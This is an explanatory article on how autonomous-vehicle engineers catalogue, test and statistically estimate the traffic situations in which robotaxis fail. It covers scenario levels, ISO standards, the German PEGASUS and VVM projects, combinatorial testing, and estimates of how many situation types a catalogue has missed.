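# How to list and predict the situations in which robotaxis fail in dense cities

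## Robotaxis, driving scenarios and the limits of test miles

A robotaxi is a taxi that passengers order through an app and that operates without a human driver inside a defined service area. Companies in the United States and China now sell hundreds of thousands of robotaxi rides every week, and most are uneventful. The rides that go wrong often involve unusual situations. Engineers and regulators want to know how many of these situations they can find before the cars carry passengers.

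The automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that together do all the driving. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) scan the surroundings many times a second. Software turns each round of readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds, predicts where each object will go next, picks a path and a speed, and sends commands to the steering and brakes. A robotaxi's ADS is level 4 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering society. At this level, the system does all the driving within set limits and does not rely on a person to take over. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), researchers at Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, likewise describe their cars as having no human driver "either in the vehicle or remotely".

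Those limits are the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the ADS is designed to drive. An ODD can shrink as well as grow. Waymo's cars used freeways in five of the company's 13 US operating areas until November 2026. Scripps News reported that California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred them from the state's freeways after cars had entered construction zones, and that Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere. An ODD includes little information about events, so something the designers never considered can still happen on a street well inside it.

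In some of those moments, a person elsewhere can give the car information or advice, but the car still does the driving. Waymo says this remote assistance gives the automated driving system context in "challenging or uncommon situations". For instance, an agent looking through the cameras might confirm that a lane is closed. This can free a stuck car, but it is too slow to help when a collision is one second away.

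### The fleets in 2026

Waymo runs the largest American service, with roughly 4,000 cars (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Bloomberg puts more than 1,200 of them in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). In California, the cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, according to state regulator data (cited in Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). They drive nearly half of their miles there without a passenger. Tesla runs a service in Austin.

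Apollo Go, owned by the internet company Baidu, is the largest operator in China. By the end of October its cars had covered more than 390 million autonomous kilometres and its network had reached 30 cities, according to Baidu's third-quarter results (2026). In an earlier announcement, in August, Baidu (2026) put the total at 350 million kilometres, of which over 240 million (about 150 million miles) were fully driverless. The distinction between autonomous and fully driverless kilometres matters for safety counts because a person on board can correct a mistake that would otherwise have caused a crash.

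Baidu gives no fleet size in either document. Its rival Pony.ai reported 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and a target of 3,500 by the end of the year, according to *小馬智行第三季業績 股東應佔虧損按年跌14%*, an article on the company's results in the Hong Kong newspaper am730. Waymo and Pony.ai together therefore have nearly as many robotaxis as there were worldwide in 2025, roughly 7,000 by a Goldman Sachs estimate in Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026).

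### What counts as driving badly

Robotaxi failures include collisions and traffic violations, including violations that hurt no one. A CNN analysis cited by Scripps News found robotaxis that allegedly ran red lights, drove into oncoming traffic and ignored emergency road closures. Waymo responded that these were largely isolated incidents.

An obstruction is a car that blocks other traffic or emergency crews, usually by standing still. An ADS stops when it finds no safe way forward, which can prevent a collision but cause an obstruction. San Francisco has complained about stuck Waymo cars that police or firefighters sometimes have to deal with, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, a Greek news report from March 2026. The broker CMC Markets reports in *BIDU, PONY and WRD* that at least 100 Apollo Go cars stopped on the streets of Wuhan on April 1, 2026, with passengers trapped inside.

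Obstructions are also the hardest failures to count. Waymo bases its published safety statistics on the crash reports that US operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Those reports don't include cases where a robotaxi delays a fire engine without a collision.

Dense streets produce all of these failures, for reasons that have little to do with speed. Parked cars, vans and buses hide people until they are a few metres away, a problem engineers call occlusion. Double-parked vehicles push traffic into the oncoming lane, so drivers no longer follow the road markings. Cones, handwritten signs and an officer's raised palm temporarily override the rules in the car's map. Much of city driving is also negotiation. When two drivers meet at a gap wide enough for one, one of them flashes their lights or creeps forward, and the other gives way. An ADS has to interpret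 these signals and give its own in a way people understand.

### One situation at three levels of detail

Testing an ADS on a traffic situation first requires a scenario, which is a written description of how the situation unfolds over time, including the road, the other road users and their actions. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* that researchers most commonly sort scenarios into functional, logical and concrete ones, which describe the same situation at three levels of precision.

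The functional scenario describes the situation in words. A robotaxi is driving along a two-way street in daylight, and a delivery van is double-parked in its lane. As the robotaxi pulls out to pass, a child steps from behind the van into its path.

Anyone can understand and discuss that, but a simulator cannot run it. The logical scenario adds parameters and gives each a range. The robotaxi travels at 20 to 50 km/h and leaves 0.5 to 2 metres between itself and the van. The child moves at 0.5 to 3 metres per second and comes into view when the robotaxi's front bumper is 5 to 40 metres away.

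The concrete scenario uses one value from each range: 40 km/h (about 25 mph), a gap of 1 metre, a child walking at 1.5 metres per second, and 12 metres of warning. The outcome can then be calculated. Suppose the brakes act after half a second and the car then slows by 7 metres per second every second, which is hard braking on dry asphalt. The car travels 5.6 metres before it starts to slow and needs another 8.8 metres to stop, for a total of 14.4 metres. It has only 12, so it hits the child at about 21 km/h. At 30 km/h, with everything else the same, it needs only 9.1 metres and stops almost 3 metres short of the child.

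The child's speed has a less obvious effect. If the car is travelling at 40 km/h and the child runs at 3 metres per second, the child has already cleared the path of a 2-metre-wide car when the car arrives. At 0.5 metres per second, the child has not yet reached that path when the front bumper goes by. The car hits the child head-on at walking speed, in the middle of the range, so a tester who tried only the extremes would miss the collision. Trying ten values for each of the four parameters gives 10,000 concrete scenarios from one short description of a van and a child. Adding rain, darkness or a second child would multiply that number.

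### Rare, difficult and dangerous

Discussions of robotaxi failures often run together three terms that the child and the van help to separate.

Criticality is how close a situation comes to causing harm. A common measure is time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. A car closing at 40 km/h on an object 12 metres away has a time to collision of 1.1 seconds, which is very critical.

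An edge case is a situation at or beyond the limits of what the designers provided for. Under the braking assumptions above, a car with 12 metres of warning can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 36 km/h or less. If the designers make the car slow down enough beside every double-parked van, a child stepping out from behind one is an ordinary case. The situation is not rare either, as Waymo says that at the scale of its fleet, pedestrians who suddenly appear from behind a parked car "happen regularly".

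The long tail consists of the many kinds of situations that are each rare but together account for a substantial share of failures. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of trouble, each of which comes up once in a billion miles. Any one of them is negligible, but the fleet would meet one of them every million miles on average. After 271 million miles, it would have met only about a quarter of the 1,000 kinds. As a result, recordings of everyday traffic contain very few of the events that matter most for safety. Zhou and colleagues describe this shortage with a borrowed phrase, the "curse of rarity."

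A situation can be rare without being hard. A person in a chicken costume using a crossing on a green signal is very unusual, but the ADS only needs to detect something the size of a person and wait. Getting past a double-parked van when oncoming drivers won't give way is hard, though it happens every day in a dense city. It is also not very critical, since the typical bad outcome is that the robotaxi gets stuck behind the van and blocks the street.

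### The grid of ISO 21448

ISO 21448, the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the car has broken. A car whose sensors and code work as designed can still do the wrong thing because a sensor cannot see through a van or because nobody specified the right response. The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them.

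| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The child appears 12 metres ahead and the car is doing 30 km/h. Tests show that it stops. | The same child, with the car at 40 km/h. Tests show that it does not stop. |
| Unknown | Nobody thought of the chicken costume, but the car would wait for its wearer anyway. | Nobody has thought of the situation, and the car would fail in it. |

The last cell has no example because an example would move it up a row. Developers can fill it in only with hindsight.

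Engineers can address a known hazard by changing the design (slowing down beside vans) or narrowing the ODD (staying off streets with heavy double-parking). They have to find unknown hazards first. The standard requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low, not proof that no unknown hazards remain, which would be impossible. The sorting of scenarios into cells also applies to only one version of one system. A software update can make a known hazard safe, but it can also cause a regression, in which a scenario that passed last month becomes hazardous again without anyone noticing.

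### How far the miles go

The simplest way to look for unknown hazards is to drive and wait for them, but driving without a failure proves little. If failures occur at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is about e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* reaches 3 (more exactly 2.996, the natural logarithm of 20). So after *n* miles with no failure, one can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 3/*n*.

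Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report. Americans at the time suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, an autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Any death would increase the distance required. To measure a death rate of that size to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive until 96 people had died, which would take about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. They concluded that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before release.

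By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the five areas for which the company publishes figures. They add more than 4 million miles a week, according to a separate update from Waymo, so they will have passed RAND's 275 million in early July. That is more than enough to test the rates of more frequent outcomes, such as injuries. RAND's figures put injuries at 77 per 100 million miles, a rate that a fleet can test within a few million miles. Waymo now reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

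The total mileage is still too small to support firm conclusions about deaths. The requirement of 275 million miles applies only if there are no deaths. It rises to about 435 million miles with one death and about 580 million with two. Waymo publishes no separate count of fatal crashes and says it has not yet driven enough for a statistically significant comparison. RAND's benchmark also covers all vehicles, including motorcycles, on all types of American roads, including freeways, while Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets in particular counties. The mileage relevant to dense streets is smaller. The San Francisco Bay Area accounts for 82.4 million of the miles, and even with no deaths there, that distance would only show that the death rate is below 3.6 per 100 million miles, an upper limit more than three times RAND's benchmark.

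The 271.3 million miles were driven by many successive software releases, and Waymo pools them. It argues that smaller portions would have less statistical power, that recent miles dominate the total, and that researchers have long pooled different makers' versions of automatic emergency braking in the same way. Pooling is reasonable for measuring how the service has affected road safety so far. It is less useful for deciding whether to release the next version, because a fault introduced in that version cannot appear in miles driven by earlier ones.

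Suppose a software release stays on the road for four weeks and drives 16 million miles. Even if it were twice as deadly as the average American driver in RAND's figures, it would have about a 70% chance of completing those miles without a death. Waymo would have to freeze its software for about 16 months to drive 275 million miles on a single release. With the 20,000 cars it reportedly wants by the end of 2027, that would take about 14 weeks, if each car drives as much as today's do. Waymo addresses this by evaluating every candidate release against acceptance criteria before it carries passengers, but those evaluations can cover only situations that somebody thought to include or that a search found.

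## The German project to catalogue urban traffic situations

Over eight years and two consecutive projects, German carmakers, suppliers and research institutes tried to list such situations before any car met them. PEGASUS (2016 to 2019) developed a method for motorways, and VVM (Verification and Validation Methods, 2019 to 2023) extended it to urban junctions. Later standards and databases still use much of the projects' vocabulary and several of their steps.

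PEGASUS had 17 partners, including Audi, BMW, Daimler, Opel and Volkswagen. BASt, Germany's federal highway research institute, puts the budget at 34.5 million euros, of which the economics ministry paid 16.3 million. The partners tested their method on a "motorway chauffeur", a level 3 system that drives the car but can ask a person to take over.

Even for motorways, which have no junctions and hardly any pedestrians, a complete list of hazards becomes very long. *Formalizing scenarios for safety testing* (Hungar, 2018) sets out the usual risk calculation, which involves listing all hazards, deriving every concrete instance of each, working out how often each instance occurs, how critical it is and how severe the result would be, and adding everything up. Hungar described the table of hazards as "A very long list!" One entry was a car that cuts in at 90 km/h after a truck has hidden it from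 an automated car travelling at 130 km/h.

VVM ran from July 2019 to December 2023, according to the *VV Methods Safety Assurance Position Paper* from DLR, the German Aerospace Center, which was a partner in both projects. VVM used a downtown junction as its example. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes VVM's first task as finding the combinations of effects that make urban traffic critical, so that testers could drop the scenarios that don't matter.

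### Six layers of one street

Two teams can compare their scenarios only if they describe a street in the same way. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) adapts a scheme from PEGASUS for this purpose. The scheme started with four layers in a doctoral thesis and grew to six. The right-hand column applies it to the van and the child.

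| Layer | Contents | The street with the van |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Lanes, markings, permanent signs, traffic lights, potholes | One lane each way and a broken centre line |
| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, trees, street lamps, bollards | Shopfronts |
| 3. Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadworks signs, cones, a fallen tree | None, unless someone has put out cones |
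| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, pedestrians, animals, a rolling ball | The van, the child, the robotaxi, oncoming cars |
| 5. Environmental conditions | Weather, light, wet or icy surfaces | Daylight, dry asphalt |
| 6. Digital information | States of traffic lights, radio messages between vehicles, mobile coverage | The next signal is red |

The stationary van belongs in layer 4 because it could drive off. A tree is in layer 2 while it stands, layer 4 while it falls, and layer 3 once it lies across the road. A traffic light's post and lamps are in layer 1, but its current colour is in layer 6. Layers 1 to 3 stay fixed for the length of a scenario, so a team can describe a junction once and run any amount of traffic through it. The split between fixed and changeable layers also matches two file formats that simulators read, OpenDRIVE for the road and OpenSCENARIO for what happens on it.

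No layer records occlusion, because what the van hides depends on where the observer is. A simulator has to calculate it for each road user from the positions in layer 4. Scholtes and colleagues also leave out goals, values and norms, since the model describes only what someone could physically observe. This is a real loss in dense streets. When an oncoming driver flashes her headlights to let the robotaxi past the van, for example, the model can record the flash but not that she is offering to give way.

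### From recordings to tests

The content of the layers comes from recordings, crash records and experts. PEGASUS used test drives, long-term recordings of ordinary drivers, driving simulators, computer simulations and crash data, along with laws and guidelines. Engineers converted the recordings into one format, calculated measures such as time to collision, and assigned each stretch of driving to a logical scenario. They then used the recordings to determine the range of each parameter and how often each value occurs.

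A single measure can miss many of the critical moments in a recording. *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023), the final report on that part of VVM, gives an example using time to collision in one type of scenario. The best cut-off identified 71% of the critical cases and correctly excluded 94% of the rest.

In VVM, experts added situations that were missing from the recordings. Their sources included guided brainstorming, video of critical scenes and the catalogues that driving schools use. The researchers also built an ontology, a formal dictionary of traffic concepts with rules that software can apply. For example, a program can use the definitions of "bicyclist" and "pedestrian crossing" to search drone footage of a junction for people cycling over the crossing where they shouldn't.

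One PEGASUS scenario is described in words as a car approaching a slow traffic jam on a bend in a three-lane motorway, in summer rain. The logical version has ten parameters, including the car's speed (80 to 130 km/h), the jam's speed (0 to 30 km/h), the radius of the bend (600 to 900 metres) and the size of the raindrops. One concrete version sets the car's speed at 100 km/h, the jam's speed at 30 km/h and the radius at 700 metres.

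The PEGASUS test plan began with simulation. A program varied the parameters of every logical scenario to find critical cases, and engineers then repeated selected scenarios with a real car on a proving ground. They also drove on public roads, following guidelines for route, weather and time of day but with no direct link to the catalogue. The plan sends "surprises" from these drives back into the database, so PEGASUS did not assume that its catalogue was complete.

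### Twenty-five tests for a blocked lane

Five values for each of the traffic jam's ten parameters would give almost 9.8 million concrete scenarios. A simulator might be able to run them all, but a proving ground never will, so someone has to choose which ones to test.

The van makes a smaller example. Take six parameters with five values each:

- the robotaxi's speed: 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 km/h
- its distance when the child appears: 6, 12, 18, 24 or 30 metres
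- the child's speed: 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 3 metres per second
- the gap between robotaxi and van: 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 metres
- the length of the van
- the distance to the next oncoming car

Six parameters with five values each give 5⁶ = 15,625 concrete scenarios. Combinatorial testing replaces them with a small set that includes every combination of values for any two parameters. The six parameters form 15 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 375 combinations to cover. Each test covers 15 of them, one per pair, so 25 tests can cover all 375 if none repeats a combination.

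Such a set exists. It has one test for each of the 25 combinations of the robotaxi's speed and its distance. The five values of each parameter are numbered from 0 to 4, with *a* as the number for the speed and *b* as the number for the distance. The numbers for the other four parameters are the remainders when *a*+*b*, *a*+2*b*, *a*+3*b* and *a*+4*b* are divided by 5. Every pair of values from two different parameters then occurs in exactly one test.

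With the same braking and car width as before, the robotaxi cannot stop in time in six of the 25 tests. The child enters its path once she has crossed the gap and leaves it after walking another 2 metres.

| Car's speed | Child appears at | Child's speed | Gap | Child has walked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 6 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m | 1.1 m | Not yet in the path |
| 40 km/h | 6 m | 2 m/s | 2 m | 1.1 m | Not yet in the path |
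| 40 km/h | 12 m | 3 m/s | 0.5 m | 3.8 m | Already across |
| 50 km/h | 6 m | 3 m/s | 2.5 m | 1.3 m | Not yet in the path |
| 50 km/h | 12 m | 0.5 m/s | 1 m | 0.5 m | Not yet in the path |
| 50 km/h | 18 m | 1 m/s | 2 m | 1.6 m | Not yet in the path |

The front of the car misses the child in all six, so all 25 tests pass. Yet the car hits her in 1,325 of the full set of 15,625 scenarios, or about one in twelve. Finding no collisions was partly bad luck, since an equally valid set of 25, with the values numbered in a different order, would include two on average. But covering every pair of values does not guarantee that the tests will include a collision that depends on four values at once.

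Six parameters form 20 triples with 125 combinations each, or 2,500 in total. Each test covers 20 of these combinations, so 25 tests cover at most 500, a fifth. Covering all of them takes at least 125 tests, and with 125, each combination of car speed, distance and child speed would still be tested with only one gap. Full pairwise coverage is therefore weak evidence about danger on the street unless there is reason to believe that no danger needs three or more conditions together.

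### The cause behind the events

Because a list of individual events would be too long, VVM looked for the causes they share. *Criticality Analysis for the Verification and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method for reducing the endless variety of traffic to a manageable number of these recurring causes, called criticality phenomena. They are factors in a scenario, or combinations of factors, that are associated with higher criticality. For example, a child behind a van, a cyclist behind a truck and a car behind a hedge are all cases of occlusion.

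The method assumes that the number of relevant phenomena is limited and that each will show up in the data as more are collected. VVM tested both assumptions on GIDAS, a German database of reconstructed crashes. Experts had listed 166 candidate phenomena, and the researchers could identify 116 of them in crashes on urban roads that involved a passenger car. Occlusion was present in 2,978 crashes, or 22.9%. (The final report gives the total as 15,417 crashes, but its percentages and chart fit 12,997.) *Criticality Analysis as part of the VVMethods Safety Argumentation* (Neurohr, 2021), presented at a workshop, gives an earlier count of 2,701 crashes with occlusion out of 12,394.

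Only 94 crashes showed none of the phenomena, and more than half showed six or more. This is weaker support for a short list of causes than it appears, because some of the phenomena are so broad that it would be odd not to find them. "Intersecting planned trajectories" occurred in 55% of the crashes, and the list also includes "intersection" and "speed". A list with such broad entries can account for nearly every crash without predicting many. The final report calls the evidence non-conclusive.

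Nor does a share of 22.9% mean that occlusion is dangerous. If a parked vehicle or a hedge hid something during 22.9% of all urban driving, crashes would show the same share by chance. VVM's estimate of risk does not settle this. It starts from the probability of meeting a phenomenon multiplied by the probability of a crash once it is there. Bayes' rule turns this product into quantities that crash statistics can supply:

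P(occlusion) × P(crash | occlusion) = P(occlusion | crash) × P(crash)

The right-hand side is 189 injury crashes with occlusion per billion kilometres. This figure helps in deciding what to study first, but it cannot distinguish a common, harmless condition from a rare, deadly one because it is only the product of the two factors on the left.

Researchers therefore next work out how each phenomenon produces danger by drawing a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In the van example, the arrows would lead from the parked van to a shorter line of sight, then to later detection of the child, and then to less room for braking. The researchers then use recordings or simulations to check whether the causes in the diagram account for the occlusion, and to estimate how much the occlusion raises the measured criticality and how much a countermeasure would lower it. The diagram also helps them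 find places to intervene. For example, avoiding such streets makes the occlusion rarer, and slowing down beside the van makes it less harmful.

This is the most promising part of VVM and the least finished. The final report's detailed example covers reduced friction, with a diagram of dozens of variables from air temperature to tyre pressure. To keep the example manageable, the researchers assumed that the road had no temporary changes and that no other vehicle affected the car. These assumptions rarely hold on a dense street. Neurohr and colleagues acknowledge that the work on countermeasures remained theoretical because the project lacked the capacity to carry it out.

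### Disturbances and unsafe commands

ISO 34502, an international standard from 2022, also groups scenarios by cause, but it starts from the task of driving. A driver has to perceive, judge what others will do, and control the vehicle, and each of these can be disturbed. In the van example, the perception disturbance is that the child is out of sight. The traffic disturbances are the child stepping out and an oncoming car that doesn't give way. Wet leaves disturb vehicle control by lengthening the braking distance. Engineers then look for the causes within each group and combine them.

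The grouping makes it unlikely that a whole category is missing, but it fits less well when nothing has disturbed the car. A robotaxi may see the van clearly, predict every movement correctly and have perfect grip, yet still wait behind the van for ten minutes because nobody specified when the robotaxi may cross the centre line. The standard's framework is also meant for limited-access highways, so a company that uses it downtown has to extend it.

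System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, comes from Nancy Leveson's group at MIT and starts from the commands in a system. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent, then draw who or what controls what, including people such as remote assistants. For each command they ask when it would be unsafe. Take the command to pull out around the van:

- The system does not give it when it should, and the robotaxi blocks the street.
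- The system gives it when it shouldn't, with a cyclist alongside.
- The command comes too early or too late, after the gap in oncoming traffic has closed.
- The manoeuvre ends too soon, and the robotaxi stops halfway out in the oncoming lane.

The analysts then work backwards to possible causes. The software may have mistaken the van for a queue at a traffic light, or a remote assistant may have approved the manoeuvre using delayed video.

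STPA can catch failures that a criticality analysis is likely to miss. VVM defines criticality as the combined risk to the road users involved if the situation continues. A robotaxi standing behind a van scores close to zero on that measure, even if it is holding up a fire engine two streets away. STPA covers that delay if the analysts list it as a loss. However, STPA produces no parameter ranges or frequencies, and its results depend heavily on which analysts take part. The methods complement each other, since analysts can use STPA to identify stopping halfway out from behind the van as a possible danger, then use a catalogue to find the speeds and distances at which to test it.

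### What the authors did not think of

Any catalogue can vary only the factors its authors chose. All 15,625 versions of the van scenario, for example, have one child. Changing the values of the chosen factors cannot add a second child, a van door that swings open or a passer-by waving the robotaxi through. Statistical methods can estimate how much a catalogue has missed, but they cannot identify the missing factors.

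Neurohr replied in 2021 that edge cases are combinations of known phenomena. If that is right, a car that slows down wherever something blocks its view is ready for whatever comes out from behind a van, including a person in a chicken costume. This is a good argument for cataloguing causes rather than events, because engineers don't have to imagine every event in advance. But they do have to identify the mechanism and the countermeasure, and VVM left those steps largely undone. Without them, engineers have to test combinations, and 166 phenomena form 748,660 sets of three and more than 26 billion sets of six.

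The reply is also weaker for failures caused by sensors and software. The check against GIDAS covered only phenomena that matter to human drivers, since those are the crashes in the database. VVM's researchers did consider machine perception, but concluded that a real system's errors, such as a network misclassifying an object missing from its training data, can be worked out only from observed failures of that system. The catalogue is meant to predict failures, but it can't list causes of this kind until the failures they produce have been observed.

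Later projects have kept the German structure and automated the work. Mosebach (2022) presented a database that turns field recordings, crash data and expert knowledge into logical scenarios with a distribution for each parameter. ISO 34501, the vocabulary standard that accompanies ISO 34502, defines functional, logical and concrete scenarios, and regulators have since written their own scenario lists. The field still lacks standard measures of how good or relevant a scenario is, a gap noted in all the earlier surveys that Zhou and colleagues reviewed.

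Language models now do some of the extraction. Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026), in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, used one to read American crash reports, including the sketches, and produce variations to run in a simulator. It got the road and the weather right every time and the vehicles' movements right in about 98% of cases. But the old limit is still visible in the published scenario language, which has only two types of road user, car and truck, so someone working from that list alone could not describe a child. The prompt does allow the model to invent another type where neither fits.

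No published study seems to have checked robotaxi crashes one by one against VVM's phenomena. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) comes closest, sorting crashes of automated vehicles into fixed templates. Of 2,295 crashes reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, 1,911 had a readable description. The researchers kept only those in which both parties were going straight or turning, because their simulator could reproduce these movements easily. That left 235 crashes, or 12% of those with a readable description. The templates allowed 25 combinations of road type, movements and roadworks, and 14 of them occurred. In 104 of the 235 crashes, both vehicles were going straight at an intersection with no roadworks.

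The other 88% of crashes were excluded because of a decision about the simulator, before anyone considered which crashes mattered. Their exclusion is not evidence against VVM, since the six-layer model can describe a reversing car. Roadworks nearly dropped out too, appearing in only nine of the 235 crashes. Parashar and Fan still kept them as a factor, whereas a standard rear-end test varies only the speeds of the two cars. When they ran the resulting scenarios with a simple driving program, the program avoided head-on collisions with other vehicles but often drove into the cones.

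## Estimating how many situations a catalogue has missed

*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) proposes a statistical rule for deciding when a team can stop adding scenarios to a catalogue. The rule covers types of scenario, such as a lane change or another car cutting in, but not how many concrete versions of each type a team should test.

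### The coupon collector

The rule comes from a puzzle about how many football stickers someone has to buy, one at a time, to complete a set. Each recorded scenario is like a sticker drawn at random, and its type is like the player pictured on the sticker. If the team knows how common each type is, it can simulate the collecting many times and find the number of recordings after which 99% of the simulated sets are complete.

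This alone doesn't help a team that already knows which types it has recorded. Hauer and colleagues therefore add an imaginary type, give it a probability such as 1 in 10,000, and scale down the other probabilities so that the total is still 1. The simulation then gives the number of recordings needed to be almost certain of seeing the imaginary type. If the team has more recordings than that and has found no new type, it concludes that it hasn't missed any type at least that common.

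In one invented example, a catalogue has 45 types of motorway scenario and 50,000 recordings. Ruling out a missing type with a probability of 1 in 10,000, at 99% confidence, takes 46,561 recordings, so the catalogue has enough. For a probability of 1 in 100,000, it takes 512,982, so the team would have to keep recording.

The formula used for miles without a failure gives nearly the same answers as the simulation. The chance that a type with probability *p* stays unseen in *n* recordings falls to 1% when *pn* reaches about 4.6, so a type at 1 in 10,000 needs 46,050 recordings. A type at 1 in 100,000 needs 460,500, which agrees with the study's two city examples, so the motorway figure of 512,982 looks about 11% too high. The simulation improves on the formula only when some known types are themselves very rare. In a city example whose rarest types have a probability of 1 in 10,000, the requirement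 is 62,250 recordings even when the imaginary type is as common as 1 in 1,000.

The guarantee is weak for a large fleet. If a car enters a new scenario every ten seconds, a type that makes up one scenario in 10,000 comes up about once in 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would meet it more than 1,400 times a day. A catalogue that passes at this level can still lack a type that is only slightly rarer.

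The result also depends on how finely the recordings are sorted. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to drone recordings of German motorways. A neural network sorted 9,841 three-second scenes into 64, 128 or 253 categories. To rule out, at 95% confidence, a missing category with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the method required 3,853 scenes with 64 categories, 29,986 with 128 and 35,773 with 253. The recordings therefore contained more than enough scenes for 64 categories, but only about a third of those needed for 128.

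Finer sorting leaves some categories with very few scenes. A category with one scene in 9,841 has an estimated probability of about 1 in 10,000, which by itself raises the requirement to about 30,000 scenes. Hauer and colleagues' conclusion that the number of types makes little difference holds only while every known type is more common than the imaginary one. The exact figures from Roßberg and colleagues warrant some caution, because the team ran 100,000 simulations when its error target required trillions. The team also balanced the scenes so that lane changes were as common as staying in lane, which is not true of real traffic.

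Other researchers measure coverage, the share of a stated set of situations that a catalogue includes. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) presents two kinds of metric, according to the summary in *What Did I Learn?* (2025). One measures the share of the ODD that the recorded scenarios cover, and the other measures the share of the recorded driving that fits the catalogue's categories. Roßberg and colleagues object that these metrics rely on tags chosen by experts and cannot detect a kind of situation that has no tag. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) requires tests to cover all "essential" scenarios in the design, so somebody must still decide which scenarios are essential.

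Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, described ways to extend their scenario collections but no established method for deciding when they had enough scenarios. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of research on testing automated driving systems, includes only one study on completeness, and that study's method does not ensure it.

### Types that turned up once

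A team can estimate how often it will meet any new type of situation, instead of asking whether a type of some chosen frequency is missing. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts that Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation is of a new type is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations.

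Suppose a robotaxi operator has logged 5,000 unusual encounters and sorted them into types, and 150 of those types occur only once. The chance that the next unusual encounter is of a new type is about 150/5,000, or 3%.

The estimate works because, if the log is shuffled, the last encounter is of a new type only if that type appears nowhere else in the log. This is true of 150 of the 5,000 encounters, so the chance is 3%. The next encounter joins a log that is one entry longer, so its chance of being new is almost the same. The estimate needs no assumption about how many types exist. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its worst-case mean squared error is at most 0.618/*n*, which for 5,000 encounters means a typical error of at most about 1.1 percentage points.

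A situation type that appears only once in the log provides little to train or test on. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) therefore estimate the share of situations that belong to types with fewer than a chosen number of examples. They used two data sets, neither of which involves driving. With finely divided types, about 95% of the activity recorded by wearable motion sensors belonged to types with fewer than five examples, and the share was about the same in 275 hospital admissions. They present this as a Good–Turing method, but they calculated the results from observed frequencies, which give unseen types a probability of zero.

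The 3% also doesn't determine how many types are missing. It could come from 300 missing types that each make up one encounter in 10,000, or from 30,000 that each make up one in a million. An operator that fixes problems as they appear would have 100 times as many types to fix in the second case.

### Two fleets with the same failure rate

One hypothetical fleet faces 1,000 hazards that each occur once per million miles, and another faces 100,000 hazards that each occur once per 100 million miles. Both meet a hazard every 1,000 miles on average, so at first nobody can tell them apart by their failure rates. Engineers then fix each hazard perfectly as soon as a car meets it.

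| Miles driven | 1,000 hazards: still unseen | Miles between unfixed hazards | 100,000 hazards: still unseen | Miles between unfixed hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 37% | 2,718 | 99% | 1,010 |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 22 million | 90% | 1,105 |
| 100 million | practically none | – | 37% | 2,718 |

After a million miles, the engineers of both fleets have made many fixes, but in the second fleet about 1,000 fixes have improved the failure rate by only 1%. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, made this heavy-tail argument in his 2018 talk *Software Risk and Autonomy*. His example compared 100 "surprises" with 100,000 over a billion test miles. In the harder case, with 100,000, the fixes increased the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

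Koopman suggested that the tail might be heavy but did not claim to have measured it. He put a question mark in the slide title "The Real World: Heavy Tail Distribution(?)", and in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) he wrote only that such a distribution "could" defeat a process of driving, finding failures and fixing them.

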